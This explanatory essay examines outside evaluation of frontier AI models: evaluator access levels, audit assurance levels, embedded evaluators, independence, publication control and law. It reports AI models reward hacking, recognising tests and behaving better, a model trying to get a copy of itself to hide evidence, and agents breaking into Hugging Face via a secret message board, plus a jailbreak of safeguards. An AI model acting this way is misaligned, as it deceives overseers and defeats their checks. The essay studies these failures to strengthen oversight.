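Suppose a company claims that its new model will not help strangers break into computer networks. Before any outside test, a reader thinks the odds that this is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. An evaluator then tests the model. If the claim is true, call the system sound, and suppose that a sound system passes 95% of the time. An unsound system passes 50% of the time, because the evaluator can try only so many requests and often misses the ones that would work. The rule for updating the odds is

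odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound system passes / chance that an unsound one passes)

The odds are now 4 × 0.95 / 0.50 = 7.6 to 1, so the reader should be about 88% confident. If the evaluator can see enough that an unsound system passes only 10% of the time, the odds become 4 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 38 to 1, or about 97%.

In this invented example, nearly all the gain from greater access comes from making it harder for an unsound system to pass. If sound systems always passed the weaker test, a pass would be worth only half a percentage point more. A second evaluator with the same access may add little, since a system that passed one set of tests will probably pass a similar set. A reader who doesn't know what the evaluator could see can't judge whether the 50% or the 10% is closer to the truth.

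### Beyond questions and answers

Most of the current debate about access goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of leading closed models had little more than black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs. The paper argues that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of. Such testing can prove that a fault exists, but not that a model has none. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With only black-box access, evaluators also can't study a model separately from the filters around it.

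*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any audit needs, because it examines the actual system instead of somebody's description of it and is easy to repeat on any kind of model. These are good reasons to keep black-box tests, and Casper's group did not propose dropping them. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong now that models can recognise some tests.

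Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read this reasoning may learn whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately did badly. But Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't reflect how they made them. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a passage in which a model plans to cheat is still strong evidence of a problem.

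Access to the internals comes in degrees. An evaluator with partial (grey-box) access might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities can find it by asking once.

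White-box access also lets the evaluator calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on open models, and found that they worked on the closed models too.

An evaluator may also be able to read information from a network's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. An evaluator with black-box access can only hold many conversations and look for signs of this. White-box access also lets the evaluator train a simple program to infer the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't, the model probably isn't using that information, though the program may have been too crude to find it.

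Testing a version of a model without its refusal training and filters shows what could happen if somebody got past them, and testing the finished product shows how well those protections work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead. A good score for the finished product may depend entirely on one filter, while a bad score for the unprotected version may exaggerate the danger to the public. An evaluator can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

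Training records can show things that published weights don't, such as whether the training data included benchmark questions. The company's own test results also help outside evaluators avoid repeating work and test what the company hasn't.

Documents and staff interviews show whether a company follows its own rules. They can also reveal warnings that test scores leave out, such as expert testers' doubts about the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

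### Access levels for the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

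| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the reasoning, try versions from different points in training and versions without safety training, switch filters off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | See word probabilities and filter responses, fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data | Settings and tools of the released product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
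| AL3 | Examine and change internal activity, fine-tune without restrictions, inspect the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They also match the levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their reading of the Code, and they accept that others may interpret it differently.

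More of one kind of access often can't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. Even an evaluator with all the training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) by questioning the model.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered companies clearly able to provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They also found that companies often gave evaluators far less than 20 business days, so access sometimes fell short of even the lowest access level.

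### What each level of audit could miss

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which rates audits by how much confidence they can justify in the company as a whole. They warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. The company may be using a more dangerous model internally, or it may change a filter the week after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once someone connects it to other software. A company can also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

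Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Deceptions it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, typically for a few weeks, through black-box access to several versions with visible reasoning, plus selected documents and a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment, including hidden models or training runs and documents that misdescribe what staff really do |
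| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews across departments | Long-running concealment, problems kept out of the sampled records, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Any system or decision, over several years, with white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring and a detailed account of how the company uses its chips | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
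| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and physical tests of chips | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in the cryptography that protects the records |

An AAL-1 auditor can honestly report finding no sign that a model helps with new kinds of cyberattack, even if the company has a second model that it never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor can rerun a sample of the company's tests to find out whether it reported only the favorable ones, and can check that the model under examination is the one customers use.

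At AAL-3, a company would find it much harder to hide a training run. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its records account for 85. The other 15 may be idle time or an undisclosed training run. If the auditors can trace nearly all of the chips' work, the company has little room to hide a large run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, and it borrows from the verification of arms control treaties.

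Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

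The scale helps readers ask what an audit took on trust, but nobody has yet measured how often audits at each level catch a company that is hiding something. If a company refuses to show an auditor something, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do, unless the company has a good reason.

### What evaluators found

Published evaluations of recent models show how much the results depend on time, access and method. In 2025 Anthropic gave two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests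 or rerun failed ones.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can be expected to complete at a given success rate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. After METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only the original scores would have thought the model could handle tasks about twice as long.

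When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every kind of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, even in long exchanges where the model was using tools. They had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that strengthened the attack. Evaluators who had only typed requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were stronger than they were.

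Test results also depend on the evaluator's budget. When the institute let models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million in tests of cyber skills, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator's budget ran out. OpenAI accepts that such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Since GPT-5, it has also shared its models' reasoning with METR and Apollo for some evaluations.

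When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI also told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) concluded that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of trouble, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that no traditional test before release could rule this out, since doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

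Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught the problem. Evaluators have begun to look earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to its conclusions. In the autumn, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

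### When a model recognises a test

A test is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists several models that speculated in their reasoning about being tested, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3, to see whether passages about being tested affected its behaviour. Removing these passages raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the passages themselves changed what o3 did. The experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

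An evaluator who reads only a model's written reasoning can miss that the model has recognised a test. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken recognition in the internal activity of a model called Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. A newer method, which turns a model's internal activity into text, showed signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. Such methods can misread a network, so these rates are uncertain. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the patterns affected the model's behaviour.

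Recognising a test does not always change the result. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a safety test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in versions of the task without that threat. The scores are reassuring, but readers would have put too much weight on them if Apollo had not seen the reasoning.

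An unsound system is more likely to pass a test it recognises. If recognition raised that chance from the 50% in the earlier calculation to 70%, a pass would leave the reader about 84% confident that the system is sound, barely above the 80% they started with. More tests of the same kind would help little if the system recognised those too.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own testers by default, including the ability to suppress a model's internal patterns linked to recognising tests. Apollo has an interest in this because evaluation is its business. But some of its strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, a developer that found white-box access useful for this purpose in its own research.

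### Letting evaluators in safely

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both companies and evaluators need protection. If a company can see an evaluator's tests, it can train its next model to pass them.

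The most detailed account of the security risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts, with funding from Google. They considered what someone could do with each kind of access:

- With the weights, a thief could copy the model outright.
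- With the training methods and data, a competitor could build something similar.
- With permission to change the weights, an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that would affect every later user.
- With ordinary black-box access, someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation.

They rate permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends make every other risk worse.

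These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That case is a strong argument against handing over copies of the weights, but a weaker one against letting evaluators examine a model that stays on the company's machines.

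Most of RUSI's remedies are ordinary security practice. The developer keeps the weights in a protected environment that prevents copying, gives each evaluator only the access the test requires, and sets logins to expire automatically. Developers and evaluators jointly vet staff, keep records of each session and agree on what to do if someone finds a dangerous ability. Contracts require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

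Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could develop their tests on a mock model, then send them to run on the real one without receiving its weights. Evaluators could also work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

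Some of the technology is not ready for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small models not in public use. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly, because security rules can become an excuse to withhold embarrassing evidence.

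### Do companies act on the findings?

Access is of limited use if nobody acts on what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center co-written by Casper, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to such findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards in developers' own safety policies.

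Of those 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then checked whether the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no such response. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

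Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86% figure. A company may fix a fault quietly, include the fix in a larger update or fail to credit the evaluator. Companies also have a security reason to say little about a weakness that attackers could still use. But if a company doesn't announce a repair, a hospital deciding whether to use the model can't tell whether the fault was fixed. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies, like those for food, drugs and finance. When the details are too dangerous to publish, the company could show the repair to the evaluator, who could then retest the model and publish whether the fault was gone.

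## What keeps an evaluator independent of the company it examines?

An evaluator with excellent access can still write a lenient report. AI companies usually choose their evaluators, can decline to invite them back, and sometimes pay them, so evaluators may have reasons to avoid offending the companies. Pollution auditors and accountants have worked under similar pressures for decades, and there is good evidence about the effects of those pressures and how to reduce them.

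### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They studied 473 factories and randomly picked about half of them for the new system, which changed four things:

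- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate technical team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest people.

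Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Remeasuring a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model. But the auditors could already climb the chimney and measure the smoke, so the false readings did not come from a lack of access.

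### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Together, these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the partners in Houston who managed the account.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They had concerns about its accounting but noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's deals. Enron went bankrupt that December, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by nearly $600 million.

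At the time, the large accounting firms checked one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects a sample of their audits, and can fine or ban the firms. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board. The law that created it also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

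Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the reform added checks on the auditors' work, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements. These checks seem to have helped. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. But inspection has not made audits dependable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately include risky audits in their reviews.

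### The promises of September 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two embedded evaluations in AI, both small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

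The OpenAI investigators received more than 1,000 unedited transcripts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But the investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

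In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Koch (2026) criticises this approach as self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

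More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Independence. Evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Variety. A company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
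- Openness. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, with only brief, narrow redactions.
- Protection. Companies should not sue or defund evaluators for reaching unwelcome conclusions.
- Access. Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

Charnock and colleagues pose seven similar design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and who hears about serious problems. They recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

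### What the companies agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The clearest published terms allow a comparison of three arrangements:

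| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and past transcripts |
| Main subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
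| Publication | No company veto over conclusions, but some redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions | One report, on released models only, with possible redactions |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

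Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

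This last rule is a serious weakness because the employee most worth hearing from may not want a manager to know about the conversation, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

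Transluce can also ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company might also use them to keep out its toughest critics without influencing any report. Enron's complaint about Carl Bass shows why outsiders should know if a company rejects anyone.

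### Who controls what readers see

Evaluators have gained some freedom to publish. OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and even the terms were confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from these contracts. In June 2026, METR noted that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

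Under the November agreements, OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right it considers essential. Apollo cannot publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

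Transluce faces a stricter rule for models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can test at least one but cannot publish the results. The published findings will therefore omit some of the most important evidence, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, will get the full findings.

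METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from its work inside the company, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR tells readers which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

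Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same, and might increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. They at least know how much is missing, which they would not if the report had been quietly edited. Another evaluator could read the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would give readers a second opinion without revealing what was withheld.

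Companies also want time to fix problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a chance to repair faults before publication. This makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but without a deadline the company could delay bad news indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details.

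Evaluators can leak secrets too. METR disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues say companies also fear that embedded evaluators will accidentally see unrelated secrets or uncover something that creates legal trouble. They suggest keeping evaluators away from work they are not assessing, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. But they think evaluators should keep editorial control so that a company cannot use confidentiality to remove criticism.

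### From access to evidence

Brookings, an American research institute, titled its 2026 article on these commitments *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator may spend months in a company's offices, read thousands of documents and still have no evidence that would change a sceptic's mind. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

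One remedy is to agree beforehand on claims that evidence could refute. Apollo will assess four at OpenAI. Each needs a different kind of test:

- *Training did not encourage subversion.* Apollo can search training records for cases in which a model earned a reward for getting round its controls. One important case would count against the claim, but finding none means little if the search covered only a small sample.
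- *Strong tests do not bring out subversion.* A positive result refutes this. A negative one depends on how hard Apollo tried and whether the model recognised the tests.
- *Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* Apollo needs records that cover nearly all internal use, because the missing part may include the attempt.
- *Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* Apollo could plant examples and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 95 of 100, readers would know something about the monitors, though a clever model might hide its reasoning better than the planted examples do.

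Such claims make it harder for either side to change the criteria after seeing the results, but they could also narrow the investigation too much. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to list the claim that its agents were not using a secret message board. Evaluators therefore need some freedom to follow up surprises, and Charnock and colleagues see this freedom as one of the main advantages of working inside a company.

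Other people must also be able to check the evaluator. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Gujarat's technical team could repeat an auditor's reading because the chimney was still there. For an AI model, the company would have to keep the exact version, its settings and the original transcripts, and then let a second team rerun a random sample of the tests.

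### After a bad finding

METR has shown that it can criticise the companies it examines. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that risks from automated research were low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that argument (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's next report, from August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In October, METR also published a report on OpenAI's agent monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in the monitoring.

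Anthropic gave METR more access five months after the critical review in May, which is some evidence that a critical review doesn't necessarily end the relationship. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR's findings threatened to stop a profitable product.

Neither METR nor Transluce can order a company to do anything. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, and can also go to the committee directly. But its published terms do not oblige OpenAI to act on a finding. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading, since supervisors work for a government that can punish a bank. Gyges makes a similar objection and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

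Charnock and colleagues want each company to make a senior employee responsible for answering an evaluator's findings, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unsolved problems would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body. The Belfer Center study found that most significant findings were met with silence. This proposal would help because a company would have to reject a recommendation openly instead of ignoring it.

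### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the laws that mention outside evaluators differ in how much they demand.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

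Illinois goes further. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass an audit that a more ambitious company failed. The developer also chooses and hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

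The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with exceptions, for example when a company has searched early enough but found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance some other way. Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts and demand access for them, so those experts would not need the company's invitation.

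US federal testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on one model from each company.

Government testers can use secret information that private evaluators lack. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has tested whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The details are not public. Outsiders learn only what the government and the company choose to publish about such a test, and a test that nobody can read about gives the public little additional reason for confidence.

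Congress has not made outside evaluation compulsory, though in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. Under such a law, a company could not avoid scrutiny by ending a contract. But the law would also give officials great influence over the tests, so evaluators would need protection from political as well as commercial pressure.

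### Who would accredit the evaluators?

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews papers on auditing AI systems made of several connected parts. More than half of the papers do not specify who the auditor is, and most of the people who would take part are neither external nor independent. About two-thirds of the audits are only proposals, so this partly reflects how young the field is. Aviation is much stricter and requires, for example, that outside auditors of an aerospace company's quality controls complete recognised training.

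Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions. The first is an accreditation programme with several levels and specialties, set up by people who evaluate AI. The second is a non-profit body, like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve this body's standards. Its involvement matters because evaluators who only accredit one another could repeat the mistake accounting firms made before 2002, when they regulated themselves.

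The AI Evaluator Forum has a more modest standard, AEF-1, which evaluators can use to describe the conditions they worked under. These descriptions let readers compare evaluations, but an accurate description doesn't mean the conditions were good. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its report on OpenAI.

An overseer also has to keep its inspection plans from leaking to the companies it examines. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company could similarly prepare for an evaluator's tests if it knew which ones the evaluator would repeat. This risk is a good reason for Brundage and colleagues' proposal that people wait before moving between companies and auditors, in either direction.

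### Evaluators with few clients

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one as a client may lose a large part of its work. Suppose ten candid evaluators and ten lenient ones each work with a company, and each year the companies drop 10% of the candid ones but keep all the lenient ones. After five years, about six candid evaluators would remain (10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9). Reports would become more favorable on average even if no evaluator changed its standards, much as a sponsor can shift a field by funding some methods and not others.

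Evaluators try to reduce this dependence in different ways. METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. TechFeed reports that METR takes no money from frontier companies, but METR acknowledges that they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI offered to pay all outside assessors, whatever the result.

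An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have other ties to it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. The field is so small that METR could hardly find enough experts with no friends in it, but it could assign people with close ties to one company to work on a different one. Donors can also favour particular causes or companies, so evaluators should disclose who their donors are.

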